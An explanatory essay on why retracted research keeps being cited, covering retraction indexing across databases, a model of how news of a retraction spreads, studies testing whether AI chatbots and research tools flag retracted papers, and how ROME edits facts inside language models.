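A reference list only partly helps identify work that relied on a retracted paper, because it doesn't show which sources are evidence for a conclusion and which are background reading. VITALITY's team needed 13 students to screen citations from one of its two databases, and 60 trained volunteers to extract data from the reviews.

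In theoretical computer science, by contrast, researchers often prove results that depend on an unproven assumption, and they name the assumption in the theorem. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), one of the most widely used of these assumptions, concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. With $n$ variables, trying every combination takes about $2^n$ steps. ETH states that, for some $c > 0$, every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps, so no algorithm can avoid exponential growth.

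In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof, found by its AI, that ETH is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, explains the result. Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, the new algorithm's running time is

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})},$$

and this exponent eventually falls below $cn$ for any fixed $c$.

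Fortnow lists three results that depended on ETH or its stronger version, SETH. Each begins with its assumption, "If ETH is true then…" or "If SETH is true then…". One is about finding a group of $k$ people in a network who all know each other. If ETH is true, no algorithm can do this much faster than checking every group of $k$. The theorem is still correct, but it no longer gives any reason to believe that the problem is hard. The problem may still be hard, though. As Fortnow points out, the implications of a false hypothesis can be true, just as a drug may work even though the trial that supported it was fraudulent.

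Szeider notes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the refutation removes the premise of every lower bound that assumes ETH or SETH. Because the papers name this premise, anyone can find most of these results with a text search. A reader who comes across one can also see from the theorem that it has lost its support, without its authors having to do anything. Documentation that names a model's exact base model would give users much the same advantage.

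A search by name misses indirect dependence. For example, SETH implied that a problem called orthogonal vectors is hard. An author who assumes this hardness directly may never mention SETH, much as a guideline may never mention the trials it indirectly depends on.

Researchers can follow indirect links too, if somebody has recorded them. Three weeks before the ETH result, Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, disproved two other popular hypotheses, one about 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and one about finding shortest paths in a network. Williams could immediately name several further hypotheses that were also false as a result, because earlier researchers had published *reductions*, methods for turning one problem into another. According to Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026),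 by Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch, reductions show that around 15 to 20 problems are equivalent to 3SUM, so a substantially faster algorithm for any one of them gives a substantially faster algorithm for them all.

Even without reductions, medical reviewers can state what their conclusions depend on. Cockayne's group did this in their 2006 review, which reported what the vitamin K result would be without Sato's three trials. Those trials came from a single centre and had unusually high-risk patients. The figures without those trials exactly matched those in the 2018 correction. The guideline cited the review but left out the caveat.

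## Why do retraction notices miss the people who need them?

Unlike the committee behind the Japanese guideline, many people who use a retracted paper probably see no warning. They may look the paper up in a database that doesn't mark it, read a copy they saved years ago, or take the reference from someone else's list. Researchers have proposed these and several other explanations, but they have measured how common each fault is far more often than how many citations it causes.

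### Databases with different answers

*Assessing the Agreement in Retraction Indexing Across 4 Multidisciplinary Sources* (Schneider, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared four places where an author might check whether a paper has been retracted. These were Crossref, where publishers register their articles; Scopus and Web of Science, two large citation databases; and Retraction Watch, which keeps its own list of retractions. In April 2023, 49,924 items with a *DOI*, the permanent code that identifies a publication online, appeared as retracted in at least one of the four. Only 3% of them appeared as retracted in all four.

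Most of this apparent disagreement arises because the databases cover different papers. Few papers appear in every database, and a database can't mark a paper it doesn't hold. The middle row below is calculated from the two published counts.

| | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as retracted in all four sources | 1,593 | 3% |
| Absent from at least one source, marked in all the others | 37,819 | 76% |
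| Held by at least one source that doesn't mark it | 10,512 | 21% |

The 21% is the better measure of disagreement, though it seems to depend on details of the method. Schneider and Salami (2023) reported almost 30% for the same 49,924 items in an earlier abstract. The mark was missing far more often in Scopus (32% of the listed items it held) than in Crossref (7%) or Web of Science (4%).

Some of these unmarked items were never retracted. When Schneider and colleagues checked 201 items by hand, 115 were retracted papers and 59 were retraction notices, apparently filed as if they were the papers themselves. A database that leaves a notice unmarked is right, but the comparison counts it as a disagreement. In *Data Quality Assessment of Retracted Papers*, Si, Salami and Schneider (2025) examined 9,937 DOIs that only Crossref listed as retracted, and expected that many were not retracted. Mislabelled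 items could therefore account for much of the 21%. These items still do some harm, because many other databases copy Crossref's data, including its mistakes.

A sample of papers known to be retracted avoids this problem. In Retraction Watch's *‘A threat to the integrity of scientific publishing’* (2024), the librarian Caitlin Bakker describes a search for 441 retracted public health papers in 11 databases and similar resources. The search found more than 2,800 records, and fewer than half marked the paper as retracted. Under 5% of the papers were marked everywhere they appeared. That is a very strict test because each paper had about six records. Even if every record had a 90% chance of being marked, only about half of the papers would pass. The share of records that were marked matters more to an author who checks one database. It also suggests that fewer people holding a copy learn of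 a correction than the 80% assumed in the made-up illustration.

These figures describe 2023. Salami, McCumber and Schneider (2024) repeat "over 1 in 5" in *Reassessment of the Agreement in Retraction Indexing Across 4 Multidisciplinary Sources*, but the figure refers to the same April 2023 list and isn't a second measurement. For the reassessment, they built a new list 15 months later, after Retraction Watch's data had become free for anyone to use and journals had retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023 alone. *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing* is a larger comparison, covering 85,392 items in 11 databases. It counts a database only for the items it holds and still finds low agreement, so coverage explains most, but not all, of the gap between 3% and 100%.

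It's less clear how many citations these gaps cause. Hsiao and Schneider counted citations to papers that were all labeled as retracted in PubMed, yet few of the citing authors mentioned the retraction. A label in one major database is evidently not enough, although it may have deterred other authors from citing the papers, which a citation count can't show. A good test would compare citations to well-marked and badly marked retracted papers of the same age and subject.

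### Late notices and old copies

Some retraction notices miss the people who need them because they come after the paper has been cited. About 400 US patents cite a retracted paper, according to Retraction Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers*. In 195 of them, the journal had retracted the paper before the inventors filed. In 92, the retraction came while the patent office was examining the application, and in 114 it came after the patent was granted. Even a perfect check on the day of filing would have missed the last two groups, just over half of the total.

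Some of this delay is avoidable. The *BMJ* published a stem cell trial on 29 October 2025, put an expression of concern on it two weeks later, and has since retracted it, according to BMJ Group's *The BMJ retracts stem cell trial*. Journals were much slower with Zatollah Asemi's trial papers. Andrew Grey, one of the researchers who reported them in 2019, called the response "pretty slow" two years later, according to The Scientist's *Integrity Concerns Fail to Slow Citation of Problematic Papers*.

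Even after a retraction notice comes out, copies of the paper often stay unchanged. Authors in medicine and biology often post a *preprint*, a version of the paper that appears online before a journal accepts it. If the journal later retracts its version, somebody has to notify the preprint server. *Downstream retraction of preprinted research in the life and medical sciences* examined this problem on three large servers by matching their preprints to Retraction Watch's database.

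Even when anyone can update a copy, as on Wikipedia, corrections can take years. A study of 1,181 Wikipedia citations to retracted papers found that editors corrected many of them quickly. But just over half of the citations were already there when the journal retracted the paper, and for these the median time to a correction was 3.68 years, Retraction Watch reports. Editors had added another fifth after the retraction, without warning readers.

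### Copied references, vague notices and silent changes

Some authors never open the paper they cite. *The Dynamics of Retraction in Epistemic Networks* (LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor, 2021) cites a 1983 study as evidence that authors often copy references from other papers. An author who does this won't see a retraction label on the publisher's website, however prominent it is.

Newer evidence is indirect. About one in 277 biomedical papers published in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, according to infoDOCKET's *One in 277 PubMed-Indexed Papers In 2026 Shows Fabricated References, Says Analysis* (2026). The audit behind this figure covered nearly 2.5 million papers and found a 12-fold rise in two years. Fabricating a reference is different from copying one, but it does show that at least some references get into print without anyone checking them, because authors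 or journals that tried to open a fabricated reference would have noticed it didn't exist.

Readers who do find a notice may not learn much from it. In the public health study, fewer than half of the notices met COPE's requirements, and no single requirement, including free access, was met by all of them. LaCroix and colleagues cite cases in which a notice implied an error when the journal had retracted the paper for fraud. Publishers sometimes have legal reasons for saying little. NISO notes that they may need an institution's consent before sharing its findings of misconduct. Vagueness probably matters most for related work. Azoulay and colleagues found that the citation losses among related papers depended on the reason for the retraction, which readers can't take into account if the notice doesn't give it.

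A publisher can also make a *silent correction*, changing an article without publishing a notice. Databases then have nothing to pass on, and readers with the old version have no reason to compare it with the new one. Silent corrections are hard to count because finding one usually requires a saved copy of the earlier version.

Changes to an article's database record are easier to trace. Salami's (2025) *Dataset tracking DOIs marked as retracted in Crossref as of April 2023* lists 208 items that were still in Crossref in July 2024 but no longer marked as retracted. Some of these changes may have corrected earlier mistakes, but the missing mark doesn't show which ones, so Salami had to look up each item on its publisher's website. NISO also warns against deleting a retracted paper's record instead of updating it, and against giving the notice and the paper the same DOI.

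### Weak incentives

Authors have reasons to keep quiet about a retraction. LaCroix and colleagues cite research showing that scientists commonly go on citing their own retracted papers, which increases the papers' citation counts. A retraction may also seriously harm an author's career. Retraction Watch describes a study which found that about 46% of authors leave scientific publishing around the time of a retraction, although the retraction may not be why they left.

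Journals also have reputations to protect, which may make them reluctant to retract papers and to publicise the retractions they do issue. This fits the Asemi case, where many of the papers still had no notice years after the complaint. But journals may also be slow because an investigation takes staff time or the evidence is unclear. Incentives are a plausible cause, but there is much less direct evidence for them than for bad indexing.

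### A model of how a retraction spreads

Even if every author and journal were honest, news of a retraction could fail to reach some people. LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor show this with a computer simulation of people who pass on what they have heard. Each person is in one of three states: *neutral* (has heard nothing), *false* (believes the faulty finding) or *retracted* (knows about the retraction). In each round, the program picks a person at random and pairs them with a random contact.

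- If one is neutral and the other believes the finding, both end up believing it.
- If one believes it and the other knows about the retraction, both end up knowing about the retraction.
- If one is neutral and the other knows about the retraction, nothing happens.

The last rule reflects an assumption about conversation, that people don't bring up the retraction of a paper that the other person has never heard of. It puts the retraction at a disadvantage. Suppose that everyone can meet everyone else, and that out of $N$ people, $U$ are neutral, $F$ believe the finding and $R$ know about the retraction. The chances that the finding or the retraction gains a person in a given round are

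$$P_\text{finding} = \frac{2FU}{N(N-1)}, \qquad P_\text{retraction} = \frac{2FR}{N(N-1)}.$$

Among 100 people, one of whom starts with the finding and one with the retraction, the finding has about a 2% chance of spreading and the retraction about 0.02%, which makes the finding 98 times as likely to spread. If the retraction instead arrives when the other 99 people all believe the finding, its chance is 2% from the start.

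If people never stop sharing, the retraction eventually reaches everyone who believed the finding, as long as some chain of contacts connects them all. In the simulations with 1,000 people, about 90% believed the finding at the peak, but nobody did by the end.

The result changes if people share news only for a limited time after hearing it. The next table shows this for 100 people when the finding and the retraction start spreading at the same time. On average, a person takes part in one conversation every 50 rounds, which gives the middle column.

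| Rounds of sharing | Conversations in that time | Typical outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 8 | The finding spreads, then the retraction largely replaces it |
| 200 | 4 | Some people believe the finding permanently, others learn of the retraction |
| 75 | 1.5 | The finding spreads somewhat, the retraction doesn't |
| 25 | 0.5 | Neither spreads |

In the model, a false belief can therefore persist even though everyone is willing to change their mind, because some people don't meet anyone who is still talking about the retraction.

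In this version of the model, with 200 rounds of sharing, a later retraction left fewer people with the false belief at the end, because more of the people who heard about it needed it. The retraction also worked better when it came from the person who had introduced the finding, since it could spread through the same contacts. In a population split into two groups with few links between them, it worked less well if it started in a different group from the finding.

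Journals should still publish retraction notices early. The main benefit of an early notice, which the third rule leaves out, is that people who see the label before reading the paper never come to believe its findings. Early retractions in Kühberger and colleagues' samples also reduced citations at least as much as later ones.

The model also leaves out journals and search engines, which can reach many people at once. It assumes that everyone accepts the finding when they first hear it and drops it when they learn of the retraction, which real readers don't always do. LaCroix and colleagues think the model fits claims that stand alone, such as a drug reducing pain, better than controversial claims that people weigh against other evidence.

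O'Connor and two other colleagues later tested one of its implications in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*. If retractions spread best among people who know the finding, well-known papers should lose more citations. They compared 5,256 retracted papers with similar unretracted ones over the five years after retraction. Papers with more citations before retraction did lose more, but partly because a paper with 100 expected citations has more to lose than a paper with one. Among papers with at least one earlier citation, better-known papers also tended to lose a larger proportion of their expected citations, but the difference was statistically significant only between papers with 1–8 earlier citations and those with more than 30.

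Retractions of well-known papers also got more attention online. Every 50 additional earlier citations were associated with about ten more mentions in the 12 months around the retraction. The time between publication and retraction made no significant difference. These results fit the model, but they would be similar if journalists and bloggers simply preferred to write about famous papers. Either way, retractions of obscure papers need more active publicity, because news of them is less likely to spread by itself.

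### Passing the mark along

LaCroix and colleagues suggest adding a source that reaches everyone and never stops sharing the retraction. In their model, this should make false belief die out again. NISO's 2024 recommended practice, which is voluntary, would give publishers and databases roughly this role. It works through *metadata*, meaning the title, authors, status and other details that software uses to describe an article.

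1. **The journal publishes a separate notice.** The notice has its own DOI and is free to read. It links to the paper, and the paper links back to it.
2. **The publisher marks the paper.** Besides changing the title and watermarking the PDF, it puts the retraction date on the first page and in a running header. The colon in "RETRACTED:" helps to tell a retracted paper from one with a title such as "Retracted Teeth".
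3. **The publisher sends out the new metadata.** NISO defines 23 fields for the paper and 20 for the notice, and treats eight of each as essential. The metadata goes to the databases and archives that received the original. The publisher also considers whether to tell preprint servers, funders and the authors' institutions.
4. **Each database displays the mark and passes it on.** The mark should also appear on mobile screens and in any reference that a user downloads.

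The practice doesn't cover ordinary corrections. It is also less demanding for expressions of concern, where publishers generally leave the title and the PDF unmarked, so a saved copy would show no sign of the concern.

Steps 3 and 4 fail if any organisation in the chain doesn't do its part. Retraction Watch's list helps because databases can use it without waiting for each publisher. Crossref now distributes the list along with its own data, and Web of Science has used it since 2022, according to Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports 2025*.

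Reference managers, the programs in which authors store papers and format citations, can show retraction warnings closer to when authors write. EndNote and Zotero can flag a paper that a journal retracts after the author has saved it, Bakker told Retraction Watch. LibKey, a tool for libraries, shows the warning in search results before the reader opens the paper. These alerts deal with late retractions and old copies, at least until the author publishes. Bakker says no single strategy is foolproof. The alerts don't help an author who types in a reference copied from another paper, and they can't flag a retraction that is missing from their data.

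There is little evidence so far on how much difference the NISO practice has made. When it won a publishing industry award in 2026, NISO hoped for "even wider adoption" but gave no adoption rate. Threads active on Crossref's user forum in May and June 2026 concerned retracted articles whose records the publisher hadn't updated, and articles that may have been marked as retracted by mistake. Repeating the search for the 441 public health papers would be a simple way to check whether marking has improved.

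Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical treatments, uses Retraction Watch's data, supplied through Crossref, to flag retracted studies in its database of trials. It has extended the check to its more than 9,500 reviews, and Retraction Watch reports that this has already found dozens that include retracted studies. Cochrane now has to work out which of those reviews' conclusions still hold. Few authors did this when Avenell and colleagues emailed them about the same problem.

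## Do AI systems recognise retracted research?

Many people now ask an AI system about research instead of searching a database and opening the papers. They don't see the retraction label on the publisher's website, so they learn that a paper was retracted only if the AI system's answer mentions it.

Whether an AI system recognises a retracted paper depends on three things, which are often mixed up in testing: whether the model learned of the retraction in training, whether it mentions the retraction without being asked, and whether the software around it looks up the paper's current status. A lookup can make up for what the model didn't learn. All the tests below that report counts used models from 2025 or earlier, which are well behind the best models of December 2026.

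### What the weights hold

The most direct test of what models learn about retractions in training is *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, which Mike Thelwall of the University of Sheffield released in April 2026. Thelwall tested three open-weight models without web access: OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, Google's Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek R1 70B. The 161 retracted papers were among those with the most attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media, which should have made their retractions the easiest for the models to recognise. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Thelwall gave each model a paper's title and abstract and asked whether the journal had retracted the paper, why, and what the notice said.

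GPT OSS identified 29 of the papers (18%), Gemma 25 (16%) and DeepSeek 19 (12%). All three models identified the same 14 papers. Independent answers at these rates would have produced less than one such paper on average, so these weren't lucky guesses. There were 125 papers that no model identified.

The models' explanations were much worse than their yes-or-no answers. They often named the wrong journal and almost always the wrong volume. Gemma attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper to fabricated data and doubts about reproducibility. But according to the official notice, the paper hadn't accurately described where its materials came from, what the researchers had measured or how they had processed the data. So the weights seem to hold a rough association between some papers and trouble, without much detail.

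False alarms were rare. Thelwall ran the same check on 34,070 valid papers from eight journals. Given titles and abstracts, the models wrongly called a paper retracted 28 times in about 48,800 usable answers, or 0.06%. But retractions are rare too. Suppose that journals have retracted one paper in 500, and that a model flags 15% of retracted papers (the average for the three models) and 0.06% of valid ones. The share of flagged papers that are really retracted is then

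$$\frac{0.002\times 0.15}{0.002\times 0.15+0.998\times 0.0006}\approx 0.33.$$

Two out of three retraction flags would be wrong, and probably more for obscure papers. An answer of "not retracted" is even less useful, because it lowers the chance that the paper is retracted only from 0.20% to 0.17%.

Thelwall suggests two reasons why the models missed so many well-known retractions. One is forgetting, since a fact that appears only a few times in the training text may leave no usable trace. The other is that the fact is in the weights but has no link to the paper's title and abstract. For example, a news story about a fraud may give the scientist's name and the discovery but not the paper's title. A model trained on the story might then answer a question about the scientist correctly but fail to connect the scandal with the abstract. Testing the same papers with questions about the scientist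 and questions about the abstract would help to tell these explanations apart.

For less famous papers, a simpler explanation is that the training text may never mention the retraction. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* reports on a sample of 145 retracted papers in peS2o, the collection of scientific papers. For 79% of them, nothing else in the collection mentioned the retraction either. An AI model did the reading for that study. Developers also train on news and other web pages, so the share for a whole training set is probably lower. This explanation is unlikely for Thelwall's 161 papers, because they drew so much attention online.

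A model might instead spot a bad paper by reading it, without having learned of the retraction. Thelwall also tested this, by asking the three models whether the papers from the eight journals contained clear errors of method. Every model found clear errors in more than half of each journal's papers, and Gemma found them in nearly all. These rates are too high for the test to identify which papers journals should retract.

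### Does a warning come up unprompted?

People who use a chatbot for research mostly don't ask whether a paper has been retracted. Thelwall told Khedkar, in *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, that an earlier study left that question out for this reason.

That study, *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025), covered 217 prominent papers, including the 161 above. Journals had retracted most of the 217, and the rest had a correction, an expression of concern or serious criticism elsewhere. In September 2024 the researchers gave the titles and abstracts to GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI offered in ChatGPT, and asked it 30 times to rate each paper's quality. None of the 6,510 resulting reports mentioned a retraction or any other relevant problem. On a scale where three stars means internationally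 excellent and four means world-leading, 73% of the papers averaged between three and four.

The model's age doesn't explain this, since only eight of the papers drew their first serious criticism after its training data ended. But nobody asked GPT-4o-mini directly about the same papers, so the study can't show which facts were missing from its weights and which it left out. If its weights held 19 to 29 of the retractions, as the weights of the three later models seem to, the model could have mentioned a retraction in 570 to 870 of the reports.

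For two other papers, the researchers had accidentally submitted the retraction notice in place of the abstract. With the notice in the prompt, the model gave these papers average scores of 1.01 and 1.13 stars, close to the lowest.

Thelwall and colleagues also took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked GPT-4o-mini ten times whether each was true. About two thirds of the answers called the claim true, partly true or consistent with research, and 1% called it false. The model called twelve of the claims true without qualification all ten times. One of these was about the earliest known species of cheetah, which was identified from a single forged fossil. The journal retracted that paper in 2012.

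The two-thirds figure isn't an error rate, though, because a claim can be true even if its paper is retracted. The researchers also didn't ask about similar claims from valid papers for comparison. The model did express doubt every time about five of the claims, three of which were about COVID-19 treatments, masks or vaccines. It may have doubted those three because its training text contained many arguments about these topics, or because OpenAI had trained it to be careful with public health.

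#### When the model has to find the paper

A different kind of question produced many more warnings. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) turned the conclusions of 93 retracted stem cell papers into questions of the form "Which study concludes that…?". ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, based 74 of its answers on a retracted paper and mentioned the retraction in 46 of them (47 according to the study's text). Grok 3 based 69 answers on a retracted paper and mentioned the retraction in 32. DeepSeek-V3 used only one of the retracted papers, without a warning, and gave made-up references in 82 of its 93 answers. None of the three wrongly called any of 20 valid papers retracted.

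ChatGPT gave a warning in most of the relevant answers in this study and in none of 6,510 in the other. Yao and colleagues found their papers by searching PubMed for titles containing "retracted" or "retraction", so any system that looked up a paper would probably find the word. ChatGPT probably did look papers up, because some of its answers about the valid papers included links. In the other study, GPT-4o-mini had only a title and an abstract, from which the researchers had removed any retraction labels. GPT-4o is also a larger model than GPT-4o-mini, but I doubt that this is the main reason for the difference.

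This matters for how to score AI systems. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites the stem cell study as evidence of a weakness, because the chatbots used 84 of the 93 retracted papers between them. But using a retracted paper with a clear warning is often right, and the score that *Dead Science Walking* proposes allows for this:

$$R_a = 1 - \frac{\text{retracted papers cited as support without a warning}}{\text{all citations that support a claim}}.$$

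If only the retracted papers count as citations, ChatGPT scores about 0.62 in the stem cell test, Grok 3 about 0.46, and DeepSeek-V3 0. If DeepSeek-V3's made-up references also count, its score rises to about 0.99, the best of the three. A benchmark that uses this score therefore also has to check that the references exist.

### Tests of tools as people use them

The broadest of the product tests comes from a group of doctors in Graz, Austria. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, published in May 2026, tried the free versions of nine tools between June and September 2025. Three of the tools, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, are made for research. The doctors picked the ten most cited retracted papers and five that journals had retracted just before 23 May 2025. For each paper they asked every tool for:

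1. an overview of publications on the topic, described by keywords
2. relevant articles on the topic
3. a summary of the paper
4. whether the paper was retracted
5. why it was retracted

A tool passed on a paper only if all five answers were right.

| Tool | Papers with all five answers right, of 15 | Papers used without a warning in answers 1 and 2, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 |
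| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The first column understates how well the tools do on any one question. A tool with an independent 88% chance of getting each answer right would pass on just over half of the papers, as ChatGPT 5 did. The doctors also marked an answer wrong if it called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction. The second column makes the tools look better than they are, because a tool passed if it didn't come across the paper.

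With 15 papers, the difference between eight and six means little. But the six general tools passed in 36 of 90 cases and the three research tools in none of 45, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that the research tools search fixed databases that their makers don't regularly update with retractions. A tool built for finding papers may also be unable to answer the last question, in which case it would fail on every paper regardless of its other answers.

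Some evidence supports the explanation about databases. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) describes the magazine's June 2025 test of four research tools, with questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Elicit used five of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without a warning. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, including Retraction Watch, and its August result for the same papers was five. This is one tool and a small set of papers, but better data is the obvious explanation for such a large drop. The doctors in Graz list the July 2025 version of Consensus, so they may have tested it before the change.

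#### Checking a list of references

Authors might also paste their reference list into a chatbot and ask which papers are retracted. Konradin Metze and colleagues tried this with 21 chatbots, including ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, in a study published in October 2025. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that 100 of the 132 papers on the list were by the anaesthesiologist Joachim Boldt, who has more retractions than anyone else. Fifty of these were retracted and 50 were valid. The other 32 papers were by other people called J. Boldt.

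On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers and about 4.5% of those by the namesakes. Both error rates are far above the 0.06% in Thelwall's test, where the models saw no authors' names. The most likely explanation is that the chatbots were partly judging papers by the author's name. A name can reasonably guide which papers to check first, but it can't establish whether a particular paper has been retracted.

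Answers also varied over time. When the researchers retested seven of the chatbots in July, three months after the first round, the chatbots described some papers as "worth double-checking". Metze considers such hedging useless in practice. It could be useful if the chatbots reliably flagged every retracted paper for checking, but they had missed more than half of them in the first round. The doctors in Graz asked every question twice, and the share of questions whose rating changed ranged from 3% (ChatGPT 4) to 25% (Consensus).

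### Newer models

These results may already be out of date. Researchers at Stanford found that almost half of the weaknesses reported in language models later disappeared, on average 16 months after the first report, according to a Russian news article (Губайловский, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*). The tests in Graz are now about 16 months old. The newest models hardly ever make up references, so the 82 that DeepSeek-V3 made up in the stem cell test are weak evidence about current systems.

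Still, the problem hasn't gone away entirely. McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, published two examples from ChatGPT in October 2026, without naming the version. When they asked for trustworthy research on whether soy labels affect taste, ChatGPT named a paper by the food researcher Brian Wansink as the most relevant study. The journal had retracted it in April 2017. When they asked for a trustworthy article on how the protein TIGIT regulates the immune response, ChatGPT recommended a 2015 paper that the journal had retracted in July 2024 for falsified data.

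Two examples are not enough to estimate a rate, especially as the post doesn't mention how many questions the two authors tried. They do show that a 2026 system could recommend a retracted paper to someone who had asked for trustworthy work. Asking current models the Graz questions about a few hundred retracted papers and a matched set of valid ones would be cheap and much more informative.

### Checking when the answer is written

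Models often use a retraction label when it is in the text they read. Thelwall's set of valid papers accidentally included three retracted ones, each with "RETRACTED:" in its title. Given the full text, the models recognised them as retracted in eight of nine answers. A developer can therefore have ordinary software check whether each paper has been retracted while the system prepares its answer, instead of relying on the model's weights.

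1. **Identify the paper.** The software takes the DOI from the search result, the link or the uploaded file. If there isn't one, it has to match the title and authors, which is less reliable.
2. **Query a retraction database.** It looks up the DOI in a source such as Retraction Watch's list. This is an exact match, so it works as well for an obscure paper as for a famous one.
3. **Withhold the paper or attach the notice.** The software either removes the paper before the model reads it, or passes on the paper together with the retraction notice and marks the citation in the answer.
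4. **Check the finished answer.** It then looks up every reference in the draft, which also catches papers that the model cited from its weights.

Labenbacher and colleagues recommend the last step in particular. Nature (2026) describes software for it called Veracity, from the company Grounded AI, which checks a manuscript's references against scholarly databases and flags any that have been retracted.

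The choice in step 3 between withholding a retracted paper and attaching the retraction notice depends on the user. Withholding is simpler, and the librarian Aaron Tay found that Scopus AI and Web of Science's research assistant do this. Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* recommends withholding as the default for academic tools. But if someone has already heard of the finding and asks about it, leaving out the paper also leaves out the warning, so attaching the notice seems better for a general chatbot.

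Attaching a correction or retraction notice only helps if the model takes account of it. The evidence from EU law is encouraging. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* tested five models by showing them the original and corrected wording of 59 legal passages and asking which applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected wording 53% of the time, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever came second. With dates and a label marking the correction, those four were right in 99–100% of cases, and the smallest, Mistral 7B, in 65%. This was an easy test because the models were asked which version was valid, whereas a user who wants a summary doesn't raise the question.

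#### Where the check fails

Tay's own tests, from 2025, cover only a few papers, but they show several ways a retraction warning can fail to reach the user. Scite's assistant and a library tool called Primo Research Assistant both had records marked as retracted, but summarised the papers without mentioning the retractions. A research tool called Undermind warned users only when the title in its database began with "RETRACTED". Tay suggests having ordinary code add the retraction mark to the citation, so that the warning doesn't depend on the model.

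The systems did worse with uploaded files. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised a retracted paper without a warning, even when the PDF had a large "RETRACTED" stamp across its pages. Tay reports that the systems often overlooked the stamp unless the user asked about a retraction. Looking up the paper's DOI would solve this in most cases, since it doesn't depend on what the PDF looks like, but it would miss some preprints because they usually have their own DOIs.

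Some tools had seemed to recognise retracted research only because the retraction was famous. Ai2 ScholarQA explained the retraction of a much-discussed 2020 paper on mentoring, apparently because other papers had described it. It then summarised another 2020 paper, whose retraction had drawn little attention, without mentioning that it had been retracted.

The check also misses retractions that are absent from its database, though these gaps may now be a smaller problem than the lack of checks. In October 2026, OpenAlex, the free catalogue from which Elicit gets its retraction data, correctly marked 392 of 397 retracted papers. Those 397 came from Retraction Watch's list, so the figure doesn't cover retractions missing from that list.

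Even a perfect database wouldn't help with a valid paper that relies on retracted ones, such as the 2006 review of vitamin K, unless the software also checked that paper's sources.

Looking up DOIs also fails when an answer repeats a claim without naming a source. For example, one of the 61 claims put to GPT-4o-mini was that green coffee extract reduces obesity. If a chatbot states this without a citation, there is no DOI to check. Software could search for papers that make the same claim, but it might find several, only one of which was retracted, and it couldn't tell which had influenced the model's weights. To correct such answers at their source, the developer would have to change the weights.

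## Can a wrong fact be corrected inside a trained model?

In the simplest tests, model editing changes a model's answer almost every time. But an edited model may give the old answer when the question is worded differently, and its answers about facts that follow from the corrected one often don't change.

### How ROME edits a fact

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) is a good method to start with because one formula describes the whole change. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested it on two early language models, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

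A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each word or piece of a word, a layer receives a *vector*, a list of numbers, and adds another vector to it. The layer's *attention* part brings in information from earlier words, and its *feed-forward* part processes each vector separately.

Meng and colleagues treat the last step of the feed-forward part as a lookup table. Its input is a *key*, a vector that represents a subject such as the Space Needle. Its output is a *value*, a vector that carries facts about that subject, such as its being in Seattle. The table is a grid of weights, the matrix $W$, and looking up a key $k$ means computing the product $Wk$. Because all keys go through the same weights, changing the value for one key can also change the values for others.

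To find out which layer to edit, Meng and colleagues ran the model three times on each of 1,000 factual statements.

1. They ran it normally on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved all the internal vectors.
2. They ran it again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely.
3. They kept the noise but restored one saved vector, to see how much of the probability came back.

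In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. The feed-forward parts contributed much more to this recovery than attention did, so ROME edits the feed-forward part of one middle layer.

The method then needs a key and a new value. For the key, the software puts the subject's name after 50 short random texts and averages the vectors that reach the table. For the value, it searches for a vector that makes the model give the new answer while barely changing how the model continues "The Space Needle is a". The new matrix is

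$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}.$$

- $W$ is the old matrix and $W'$ the new one.
- $k$ is the subject's key and $v$ the new value.
- $v - Wk$ is the gap between the new value and what the table returns now.
- $C = KK^\top$ summarises the keys that the layer normally receives. The columns of $K$ are such keys, and the researchers estimate $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text.
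- $C^{-1}$ is the inverse of $C$, and $^\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row. The top of the fraction is therefore a matrix and the bottom a single number.

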